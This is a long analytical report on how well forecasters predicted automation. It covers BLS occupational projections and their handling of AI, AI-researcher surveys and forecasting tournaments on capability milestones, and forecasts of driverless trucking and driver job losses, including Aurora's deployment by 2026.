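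BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 reports that the agency correctly projected growth or decline for 86 per cent of occupational groups. Predicting growth for every group would have been almost as accurate, at 82 per cent, because most occupations grow when total employment does, and 18 of the 22 major groups grew. BLS's accuracy was 77 per cent in the 2012–22 evaluation, but part of the rise comes from a change in how BLS treats occupations whose codes have changed.

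BLS was further off on the amount of growth. It projected an average of 6.5 per cent for 2014–24, but the actual figure was 12.9 per cent. The agency attributes the gap to the recovery from the 2007–09 recession and later from the pandemic.

### Right direction, wrong size

In *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, Heppner (2024) concludes that BLS often gets the direction of change right but underestimates its size. By his estimate, the mix of jobs has changed two to three times as much as BLS projected. His most extreme example is data scientists, whose number grew by 553 per cent when BLS had projected 23 per cent.

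Handel's figures support the lower end of that range. On average, growth in the 26 occupations differed from the average for all US jobs by 8 percentage points in the projections for 2008–18 and by 17 points in the outcomes. BLS also underestimated the change in a case it presents as a success. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, recall that analysts foresaw the effect of digital cameras on photographic process workers before it appeared in the data. The analysts projected a decline of 23.6 per cent for 2004–14, but employment fell by 67 per cent, from 86,300 to 28,800.

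This pattern does not in itself prove that BLS is too timid, because a forecaster who can foresee only part of what will happen should predict smaller changes than those that occur. If the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is r, the forecasts with the smallest squared error vary only r times as much as the outcomes. Atalay's 25.6 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 and his 16.3 per cent to about 0.4, so actual growth would have varied two to two and a half times as much as even well-calibrated projections, which is close to Heppner's estimate. A projected decline of 5 per cent therefore does not guarantee that the actual decline will be small. Heppner recommends that BLS publish ranges, and BLS advises readers to concentrate on the direction and relative size of the changes.

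### Do the projections beat past trends?

The economist Maxim Massenkoff has tested the longest record, the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, in which BLS publishes its job prospects and which began in 1946 as a guide for returning soldiers. His 2025 working paper, *How predictable is job destruction?*, compared editions from the 1940s to the 1990s with later employment. The third of occupations with the best outlook grew by 57 per cent over two decades and the third with the worst by 12 per cent, according to *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of the radio programme The Indicator from Planet Money on which he discussed the results. The handbook sometimes gave quite specific reasons, as in the 1970s, when it predicted less work for barbers because men were wearing their hair longer.

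Massenkoff now works for the AI company Anthropic. In a 2026 paper for the company, he and Peter McCrory wrote that official projections had "added little predictive value beyond linear extrapolation of past trends". He was more favourable on the radio, saying that trends accounted for much of the handbook's success, but that the handbook was slightly better and he would choose it if he could have only one source.

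The Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026), by Kyle Fee and Theresa Dunne, found a larger advantage for official projections over extrapolating past trends. It compared forecasts for 647 occupations in 36 states from 2014 to 2024. The national BLS projections missed by an average of 28.2 percentage points and the states' own projections by 28.5, while continuing the 2009–14 trend missed by 34.7. The trend's correlation with actual growth was only 0.04, compared with 0.23 for the national projections. All three average errors were more than three times the average growth of 8.3 per cent.

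But this was an unusually weak version of trend extrapolation. Fee and Dunne used only five years of data, starting in a deep recession. Sampling errors in the job counts also make trend extrapolation look less accurate. If the survey overcounted welders in Vermont in 2014, the trend up to that year would look too steep and the growth after it too low.

Handel's ten-year trends did about as well as the BLS projections, and each came closer to the outcome for 13 of the 26 occupations. BLS had the smaller average error, 15 points against 19, mainly because it did not expect translator jobs to keep growing as fast as they had. The trends had a slightly smaller median error, 11 points against 13. They have an unfair advantage, since they run to 2009 and BLS made its projections from 2008.

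BLS also compares its projections with a simpler rule that assumes every occupation keeps its share of total employment. For 2014–24, the projections' errors in the shares of detailed occupations added up to 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the rule, and the projections were more accurate for 475 of 820 occupations. Their clearest successes were in production, office work and skilled health care, where the trends were long established.

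Massenkoff and McCrory's claim is therefore roughly right, though a little harsh. Analysts' judgement helped most after a boom, when they rightly expected growth to slow. For the four shrinking occupations in the table above, continuing the trend would have cut the average error from 32 points to 12. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but shrinking occupations matter most in a debate about job losses.

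### How BLS treats AI

Machovec and other BLS economists explained in February 2025 how the agency was handling generative AI. It treats AI like any other technology and changes a projection only when research supports a clear expectation of how employment will be affected. They defend this caution by noting that BLS did not adjust its projections for truck drivers to account for self-driving vehicles in the 2010s, and the number of truck drivers kept growing.

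BLS did adjust its projections for some occupations, including claims adjusters, who assess damage for insurance companies. Insurers already use drones to photograph damaged property, and AI can turn the pictures into a first estimate of the payout, which used to be the adjuster's job. It can also summarise policies and other documents. BLS concluded that insurers would need fewer adjusters for the same number of claims and projected that employment would fall 4.4 per cent, from 345,200 jobs in 2023 to 330,000 in 2033. The count for 2024 was 356,100. One year's rise does not refute a ten-year projection, and BLS raised the projected decline to 5.1 per cent in its next round of projections.

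BLS reached the opposite conclusion for software developers from similar evidence, projecting employment growth of 17.9 per cent for 2023–33. Machovec and her colleagues accept that AI is well suited to developers' tasks, but argue that cheaper software could increase demand for software, as in Bessen's model. They are making a judgement that demand will be elastic enough to support this growth, and they acknowledge that the evidence can be read in other ways.

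The BLS projects that total employment will grow by 3.1 per cent between 2024 and 2034, from 170.0 million to 175.2 million. The agency again assumed full employment and gradual technological change, and wrote that displacement typically takes longer than technologists expect. It allowed for AI in dozens of occupations, but the projected effects are modest. It expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5.5 per cent and medical transcriptionists by 4.9 per cent, while the number of paralegals hardly changes.

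Massenkoff and McCrory compared these projections with "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's work that people already do with Anthropic's model Claude, with more weight on uses that fully automate a task. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. Even for programmers, the most exposed occupation at 75 per cent, that implies growth only about 4.5 points lower over ten years than for an occupation with no exposure. Projected growth had no such relation to an older measure of what language models could do in theory.

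BLS replaced the 2024–34 projections with a new set in August 2026. Projected growth in computer and mathematical occupations fell from 10.1 per cent to 7.3 per cent, though the group is still projected to grow twice as fast as total employment. Office and administrative work is projected to lose 752,100 jobs, more than any other group. In a factsheet issued with the new set, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, BLS says its research now covers AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks with little supervision. The agency considered assuming faster productivity growth, but if productivity rose equally in every industry, its method would give higher output and the same number of jobs. BLS says it has no data to estimate different effects by industry.

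BLS now publishes occupations' exposure to AI separately from its employment projections. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sorts 831 occupations into four levels, from low to very high, by combining three theoretical measures with data on the use of Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The agency warns that a category is not a forecast of employment, pay or adoption. The theoretical measures are also dated, since they describe AI as of mid-2023 or earlier.

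### The 2019–29 projections so far

BLS made its projections for 2019–29 before the pandemic and ChatGPT. Later releases of the same series give actual job numbers for some of the occupations Handel studied.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2019–29 | Change so far |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +3.7% | +4.6% by 2025 |
| Paralegals | +10.4% | +11.4% by 2024 |
| Lawyers | +4.0% | +5.5% by 2023 |
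| Customer service representatives | −2.0% | −6.8% by 2024 |

Total employment passed BLS's 2029 projection years early, as did the numbers of paralegals, lawyers, truck drivers and financial advisers. Writers on automation had considered paralegals and lawyers exposed. The number of translators had fallen slightly by 2024, although BLS had expected it to grow by a fifth.

The largest miss in the table is for customer service representatives. BLS underestimated the occupation's growth in 2008–18 and has so far underestimated its decline. By 2024 the percentage of these jobs lost was already more than three times what BLS projected for the whole decade. The timing does not show how much of the decline AI caused, because the period includes three years before ChatGPT, and firms had long been moving such work abroad.

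More recent figures from the employer survey also suggest that the 2024–34 projections may understate job losses. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reports that the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180 in the year to May 2025. BLS had projected a loss of 153,700 over ten years. The number of general secretaries and administrative assistants fell by 31,030 in that one year, slightly more than the 30,800 BLS had projected for the decade. The two series are not fully comparable, and the survey registers losses late, so some of these jobs may have disappeared before 2024. But if losses continue at close to this rate, BLS will again have predicted the direction correctly and badly underestimated the size.

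## Dates that AI researchers and forecasters gave for automating tasks

BLS forecasts jobs, and it allows for a technology only where its analysts see clear evidence of an effect. Surveys of AI researchers ask when machines will be able to do particular kinds of work, regardless of the effect on jobs. The best-known survey is reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 per cent) responded in May and June 2016. Most respondents worked at universities. They had spent somewhat less time in the field than a sample of non-respondents (8.6 years against 11.1), but came from much the same regions.

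### How the survey arrived at its dates

Grace and her colleagues asked about 32 tasks and several whole occupations. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not any wanted to. Some respondents estimated how many years it would be until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. Others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10 or 50 years.

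The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the task being feasible within t years, the pooled forecast of n people is the average:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The survey's "median" date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5, not the middle respondent's answer. Writers who use the middle respondent's answer get different dates from the same survey. Few people answered each question, because each respondent saw only some of them. Translation and essays had 42 respondents each, and mathematical research had 31.

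### The 2016 dates in late 2026

The respondents forecast only whether a machine could do the work, which the third column of the table covers. The last column covers actual use.

| Work | Date for an even chance | Can a machine do it? | Do machines do it in the economy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Yes, in widely used languages | Yes, on a large scale |
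| Writing a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Yes, since about 2023 | Hardly anyone did this for pay |
| Driving a truck | 2027 | On some routes | Very little |
| Selling in a shop | 2031 | Not the whole job | Only parts of it |
| Surgery | 2053 | Not the whole job | Only parts of it |
| Proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Largely, since 2026 | As a tool for mathematicians |

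The date for translation was about right, though the question set a modest standard and many professional translators still have work. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander says AI reached the essay milestone in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. He calls the forecast exactly right because the median respondent had said 2023, but the date from the pooled curve was three years too late.

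The date forecast for truck driving is still a year away. Driverless trucks carry freight on a few American routes, but the question was about machines that could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. The 2024 date for telephone banking is harder to score because the machine must not annoy customers more than human operators do.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked all 32 tasks in March 2023 and judged that 10 had become feasible. The respondents' probabilities had implied about 9. He calculated a Brier score of 0.19 for their forecasts (lower is better). If every date had been later or earlier by a factor of 1.5, the score would have been 0.26 or 0.27. The respondents therefore had the overall pace about right.

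Respondents were worse at predicting which tasks AI would master first. A forecaster who gave every task a 31 per cent chance, the share that AI did master, would have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known that share in advance. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. Respondents had expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds within three years and to fold laundry as fast as shop staff within six. By Alexander's grading, neither had happened by 2023.

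### Why "tasks" and "occupations" gave different dates

Grace and her colleagues also asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the pooled forecast, the chance of this reached 50% after 45 years. A smaller group answered a similar question about every occupation, and their forecast reached 50% after 122 years. The gap makes little sense if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, because machines that could do every task could then do every occupation.

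The gap persisted when AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | All tasks, even chance (answers) | All occupations, even chance (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) |
| 2022 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write that they do not know why respondents gave later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases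 may have led respondents to give later dates. Some may have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Others may have given dates for adoption, although the instructions in 2022 and 2023 were to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The dates for a 10 per cent chance are much closer together, at 2027 and 2037 in the 2023 survey. Most of the gap therefore concerns how long the hardest work will take to automate. That fits the idea that naming a last job influenced the answers, but nobody has tested that idea.

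The forecasts also depended heavily on how the question was asked, which should have made no difference. In 2023, people who were given probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and her colleagues averaged the two into a single date of 2047 because they had no evidence that either was more accurate.

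### How the dates moved

The forecast date for automating all tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier over the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the whole group. The date for all occupations moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. With only 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022, some of that may be noise. Dates for the 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023.

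The 738 researchers who responded to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) predicted individual tasks less accurately than the 2016 respondents. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI achieved earlier than they expected and none later. All the predicted dates were still in the future at the time of the count, so it could include only early achievements, but respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening that soon. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though a program had beaten champions in 2019. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

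Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and would give the same number whenever they were asked. If so, each predicted date should have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If respondents had held firm views about the calendar year, the dates should not have moved. The median shift was three years.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

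AI researchers may know the technology without being good at forecasting. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) or experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views, even though participants had incentives to persuade one another.

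By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
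| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

When these four forecasts are scored as yes-or-no events, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50 per cent.

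Forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH even before the tournament. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 for four benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7 per cent on MATH by mid-2022, but the best system reached 50.3 per cent. In the tournament's first round, superforecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that the score would be above 55 per cent in 2024. It reached 69.6 per cent by June 2023. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had missed the jump to 50 per cent, which Google's Minerva model achieved around the time they submitted their first forecasts. They raised their estimates in the later round, but not by enough.

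Although the experts did better on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate across all of the tournament's resolved questions. Individuals in both groups did worse than simple trend extrapolation and worse than a rule that nothing would change. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen, so its success does not show that it would have predicted results on AI benchmarks.

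### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In 2016, researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates, in 2050, and to routinely prove publishable theorems on its own in 2059. Respondents in 2023 still thought AI was 22 years from proving such theorems and 27 years from solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Opinion had become more divided by 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts in one survey gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30 per cent chance.

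AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems. The 2023 respondents had given such a result a 50% chance by 2050.

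The survey questions required more than proving a theorem. In the 2016 survey, the machine also had to choose the theorems, and to do both routinely. In the 2023 survey, it had to solve the open problem without further human input. A strict judge might therefore not count either milestone as reached yet, but the forecasts would look accurate only if reaching them took another two decades.

### Capability errors and impact errors

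These records suggest that forecasters tend to expect capabilities too late and economic effects too early. Software could write, program and prove theorems sooner than most of them expected, but the job losses that many readers inferred from Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent figure had not appeared by 2021. A forecaster can make both errors at once, by expecting a tool to work later than it does and underestimating how long firms will then take to reorganise around it.

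Driving does not fit the first half of the pattern. In 2013, Frey and Osborne were too early about truck driving, both the capability and the jobs. The 2016 researchers were more cautious, and their date of 2027 may be off by only a few years. They were also too early about laundry and some video games. Forecasters therefore expected capabilities later than they arrived mainly in language, code and mathematics, and not in physical work.

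The same tournament participants who underestimated progress on AI benchmarks overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines did. Progress in these technologies depends on building plants and cutting their costs, so these errors are more like misjudging adoption than misjudging a test score.

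Economic forecasts can also be too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected very rapid progress. Their forecasts were close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected a best score of 40 per cent, and the actual best was 40.7. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error, but even with the right one, growth at the top of the range that many respondents assumed would have given only about $19 billion.

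Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which is evidence of adoption, but not how much more those customers produce or how many people they employ. The survey is therefore a counterexample to the idea that forecasters always expect adoption too soon, but it doesn't show whether they expect job losses too soon. In some jobs, though, such as customer service, employment fell faster than BLS projected.

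The capability and impact forecasts also come mostly from different people, so the contrast between them may partly reflect who answered which question. Grace and her colleagues asked when machines could replace truck drivers, but not how many drivers would have jobs in 2027. The tournament will allow a fairer test in 2030, when its questions on labour force participation in OECD countries and on software's share of US GDP resolve, because the same participants also forecast the AI benchmarks.

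## Trucking: forecasts of driverless freight and driver job losses

In the mid-2010s, truck driving became the standard example of a large occupation that AI would soon eliminate. Frey and Osborne expected it to be automated in the first wave, and AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of doing the job by 2027. Engineers, banks and transport bodies made more detailed forecasts, which show that many steps must follow the development of self-driving trucks before drivers lose their jobs.

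### The forecasts of 2016 to 2018

In October 2016 a self-driving truck carried about 52,000 cans of beer 120 miles along a Colorado highway while its driver sat in the back of the cab. Otto, a start-up that Uber had recently bought for a reported $680 million, had built the system. The test took place in light traffic and good weather, under police supervision.

Five months later Otto's co-founder, Lior Ron, said he expected driverless trucks to drive routinely on US freeways within ten years, as Vanian (2017) reported in *In 10 Years, Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Trucking, Says Otto Exec*. He thought AI would be a "co-pilot" for the foreseeable future, and that drivers would spend less time on freeways and more in cities. He did not predict mass job losses.

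In the Richmond Fed's *Robots for the Long Haul* (2017), Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, who ran the start-up Starsky Robotics, predicted that within five years a truck driving itself on an interstate would no longer be an extraordinary sight. The article also cites a 2013 Morgan Stanley estimate that self-driving trucks could cut the number of drivers by two-thirds. Even if the remaining third earned 50 per cent more, the industry's labour costs would halve.

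The most widely reported job-loss figures came from the International Transport Forum's *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017). The Forum is an intergovernmental body that advises on transport policy. It estimated the demand for drivers in the United States and Europe with a simple product:

Drivers needed = kilometres driven by trucks × drivers per kilometre × (1 − driverless share)

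For the United States it used 8.1 drivers per million kilometres, or about 123,000 kilometres (76,000 miles) per driver per year. The driverless share depended on which of four scenarios it assumed:

| Scenario | Long-distance routes | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No driverless trucks | No driverless trucks |
| Conservative | A few markets, from about 2030 | A few cities, from 2033 |
| Regulated | All routes open from 2028 | From 2030 |
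| Disruptive | Half of routes from 2021, then more | From 2022 |

Without driverless trucks, the two regions would need 6.4 million drivers in 2030. In the regulated and disruptive scenarios, 3.4 to 4.4 million of those jobs (53 to 69 per cent) would become redundant, which is the source of the headline that 50 to 70 per cent of driving jobs could go by 2030. The Forum said its scenarios were "not probabilistic forecasts", and the other two showed few or no losses by that year.

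The Forum also expected fewer drivers to be displaced than jobs to become redundant. It expected only 5.6 million people to be willing to do the work in 2030, and it assumed that news of driverless trucks would put off most new recruits in the fast scenarios. After allowing for both, it estimated that just over 2 million drivers would be displaced. Its projections included ordinary growth in freight but not the extra demand that cheaper and faster transport would create, although it thought driverless trucks could cut the cost of long-distance freight by about 30 per cent. If cheaper transport had raised freight volumes by 20 per cent, for example, the worst case would have left 2.4 million jobs instead of 2.0 million.

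In 2017, Goldman Sachs estimated that self-driving vehicles would eliminate about 300,000 driving jobs a year at the peak, according to FreightWaves' *Beyond the headlines*. The figure is easy to misread because Goldman placed the peak about 25 years ahead, in the early 2040s, and included taxi and bus drivers.

### Why Viscelli's estimate was so much smaller

Goldman counted about 4 million driving jobs as potentially affected, 3.1 million of them in trucks. FreightWaves described 1.7 million of the truck drivers as long-haul, but that number matches the official count of all heavy and tractor-trailer drivers, including those who drive cement mixers or make local deliveries. Anyone who treats them all as long-haul drivers is assuming that a system that can stay in its lane on an interstate can also find a loading bay, reverse into it and get a signature.

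Viscelli (2018), in *Driverless?*, estimated that driverless trucks could plausibly take 294,000 jobs. Earlier studies and news stories had described nearly all of the roughly 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers in the United States as at risk. Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania who had studied long-haul drivers, interviewed engineers, trucking firms, drivers and unions for the study.

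Most of the people he interviewed thought trucks would be able to drive themselves on highways fairly soon, but that reliable driving on local streets was decades away. Drivers also couple trailers, refuel, inspect the vehicle, deal with customers and sometimes load the freight. He therefore expected firms to divide each journey at transfer hubs, which he called "autonomous truck ports", beside highway exits on the edge of cities. A local driver would bring a trailer to the hub, a driverless tractor would pull it along the highway to another, and a second local driver would deliver it. On a typical 500-mile haul, the highway part might be 450 miles.

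Splitting a journey like this pays only if the highway part is long, the driver has few other duties, and the firm is big enough to buy and run the new trucks. These conditions rule out local delivery. They also rule out most specialised work, such as moving cars, gases or wind-turbine parts. What remains is general and refrigerated freight that fills a whole trailer, and the trips that parcel and "less-than-truckload" companies make between their own depots. (Less-than-truckload companies combine several customers' shipments in one trailer.)

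No dataset counted the drivers who did this work, so Viscelli estimated their number from the revenue of the largest carriers.

| Type of work | Revenue of large carriers | Revenue per driver | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trailers, general freight | $30.5 billion | $174,000 | 175,000 |
| Full trailers, refrigerated | $7.6 billion | $209,000 | 36,000 |
| Less-than-truckload, between depots | $33.7 billion | $266,000 | 51,000 |
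| Parcels, between depots | not used | not used | 32,000 |
| Total | | | 294,000 |

The division gives 127,000 drivers for less-than-truckload carriers. Viscelli assumed that 40 per cent of them, or 51,000, drove between depots. He had heard figures from 20 to 45 per cent, and 25 per cent would have given 32,000 jobs. For parcels, he counted the tractors that UPS and FedEx appeared to use for driving between depots.

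The result is an estimate of exposure at large firms, and it could be too low as a forecast of displacement. The revenue lists leave out small carriers, but Viscelli expected some firms that couldn't buy driverless trucks to close or sell up, and their drivers could also lose work. He also left out companies that carry their own goods.

The figure of 294,000 doesn't subtract any new jobs. Viscelli expected cheaper freight and online shopping to create many local driving jobs, perhaps more than automation removed. His main worry was pay. Less-than-truckload drivers averaged about $69,000 a year, while seaport drivers, whose work most resembles the shuttle runs to and from transfer hubs, earned $29,000 to $35,000.

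Viscelli's total is close to Goldman's 300,000, but Goldman's figure is for jobs lost per year across several occupations, while Viscelli's is for all the threatened jobs in one occupation.

### Drivers' jobs and pay

The number of heavy-truck drivers kept rising while these forecasts circulated. Handel's article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) shows an increase of 8.9 per cent, from 1.80 million in 2008 to 1.96 million in 2018. BLS had projected an increase of 12.9 per cent. It fell short mostly because BLS had overestimated job growth in general. BLS expected truck driving to grow 2.8 percentage points faster than total employment, and the actual difference was 2.3 points. Automation did not cause the shortfall, since no driverless trucks were carrying freight on public highways. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have been less accurate than the BLS projection, because the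 number of drivers had fallen by 0.5 per cent between 1999 and 2009.

BLS projected that driver jobs would grow by only 1.5 per cent between 2019 and 2029, from 2.03 million to 2.06 million, but the count passed that level years early. The projection has so far been too low, whereas the forecasts of mass redundancy implied it would be too high.

Pay also rose, at least until 2017. Average earnings in long-haul general freight, the largest group in Viscelli's table, went from $48,000 in 2013 to $53,000 in 2017, according to figures he took from the American Trucking Associations, the carriers' trade body. Median pay for heavy-truck drivers was $42,480 in 2017. Talk of automation does not seem to have deterred people from becoming drivers either. The head of an association of driving schools told FreightWaves there was no hard evidence that it had affected recruitment.

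None of this tests what driverless trucks do to employment once they are in use. For that, there have to be enough of them.

### Driverless freight in late 2026

Aurora Innovation began hauling freight in driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. Troy (2025) reported that it added a roughly 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso that October, when it had five trucks in regular operation. By early 2026 it was running on ten routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, according to *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles*.

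Accounts of Aurora's trucks differ on whether anyone was aboard, partly because "driverless" can mean that nobody is driving or that nobody is in the truck. In 2025 the trucks drove themselves, but a person rode in the cab as what Aurora called a "partner-requested observer". According to its announcement on the Arizona Technology Council's page *aurora expands driverless trucking service*, Aurora planned to start hauling freight without observers in the second quarter of 2026, using a new fleet built by the truck manufacturer International. It launched these second-generation trucks in late July, slightly behind schedule. Paxton (2026) reports in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that Aurora's total had reached 440,000 miles by June, so an observer was probably in the cab for most or all of those miles.

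Even if the software did all the driving, 440,000 miles is a small amount. Six American truck drivers would cover slightly more in a year, at the International Transport Forum's average of 76,000 miles each.

Aurora expected its fleet to grow quickly in the second half of 2026, reaching a couple of hundred trucks by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. The company has missed or only just met several earlier targets. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that Roush, which fits trucks with Aurora's equipment, aimed to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by December.

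Aurora expected 200 trucks to earn about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each, and aimed to charge more than $2 a mile, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. At that price, each truck would cover at most 200,000 miles a year. That is about 2.6 times what a human driver covers, which is possible because software needs no rest breaks. The fleet would replace the highway driving of roughly 520 people, too few to detect in the job count for an occupation of more than 2 million.

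Other developers were further behind. In late 2025, Kodiak, a Californian company, had ten driverless trucks working for the oilfield supplier Atlas Energy Solutions. But it had not begun driverless long-haul service by September 2026, when Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that a launch was on track for the end of the year. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Volvo and its partners started a service in Texas in the autumn.

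### What slowed deployment

The beer delivery took place on a clear day. Nine years later, FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported that Aurora was still testing whether its trucks could drive without human help in rain and strong wind, and that it expected to finish with a software release in January 2026. Those conditions are common enough to practise in, but rarer events, such as an unusual load falling onto the road, may never come up during testing.

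This makes safety hard to prove by driving alone. If a fleet has driven N miles without an incident, and incidents occur independently at a constant rate, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/N per mile. Aurora's first 250,000 incident-free miles therefore ruled out rates above one incident in 83,000 miles, roughly the distance a human driver covers in a year of work. Showing that driverless trucks have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would take vastly more miles. In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, suggested that regulators worldwide would require about 10 billion kilometres of driving before approving self-driving vehicles.

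Developers instead assemble a "safety case", a structured argument that combines road miles with simulation, engineering analysis and tests of what happens when parts fail. This takes time, and each new type of truck needs its own safety case. Aurora had to complete one for the International trucks before it could remove the observers. Kodiak said in September 2026 that its long-haul safety case was 93 per cent complete, by a measure the company defines itself.

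Rules mainly affected where the trucks could go. In 2017 the International Transport Forum found that governments generally allowed tests but not driverless operation. California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak, only in August 2026. The Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). But Aurora had been allowed to run in Texas since April 2025 and had only five trucks in service there six months later. The observers rode at a business partner's request, which also suggests that the law was not the reason people stayed in the cab.

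Cost is a more likely reason for the small fleet. Industry representatives had told the Forum that driverless equipment might add less than 5 per cent to the price of a truck, but it has cost Aurora more than that. Aurora waited to expand beyond a handful of vehicles until it had its second-generation equipment, which it expected to cut hardware costs by more than half.

The delays were expensive. In the second quarter of 2026, Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million. Its operations used $225 million of cash, and at that pace the nearly $1.2 billion it held at the end of June would last a little over five quarters. Many companies did not have investors patient enough to help them survive such a period, and Paxton calls the industry of the early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects".

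Of these obstacles, the evidence is strongest for safety validation and equipment, because they held Aurora back even where the law allowed it to operate. Lack of money probably did more to reduce the number of competitors.

### The comparison with robotaxis

Robotaxis advanced faster, which few people in trucking had expected. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so the service is not yet efficient. But they do drive themselves on city streets, the part of a driver's job that most of Viscelli's interviewees had thought was decades from automation.

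Highways are simpler to drive than cities, which was the usual argument for driverless trucks. But a loaded truck is heavier than a car, takes much longer to stop and travels at high speed, so a mistake can do more damage. A driverless taxi can also stay within one well-mapped city and pull over at low speed when its software has low confidence.

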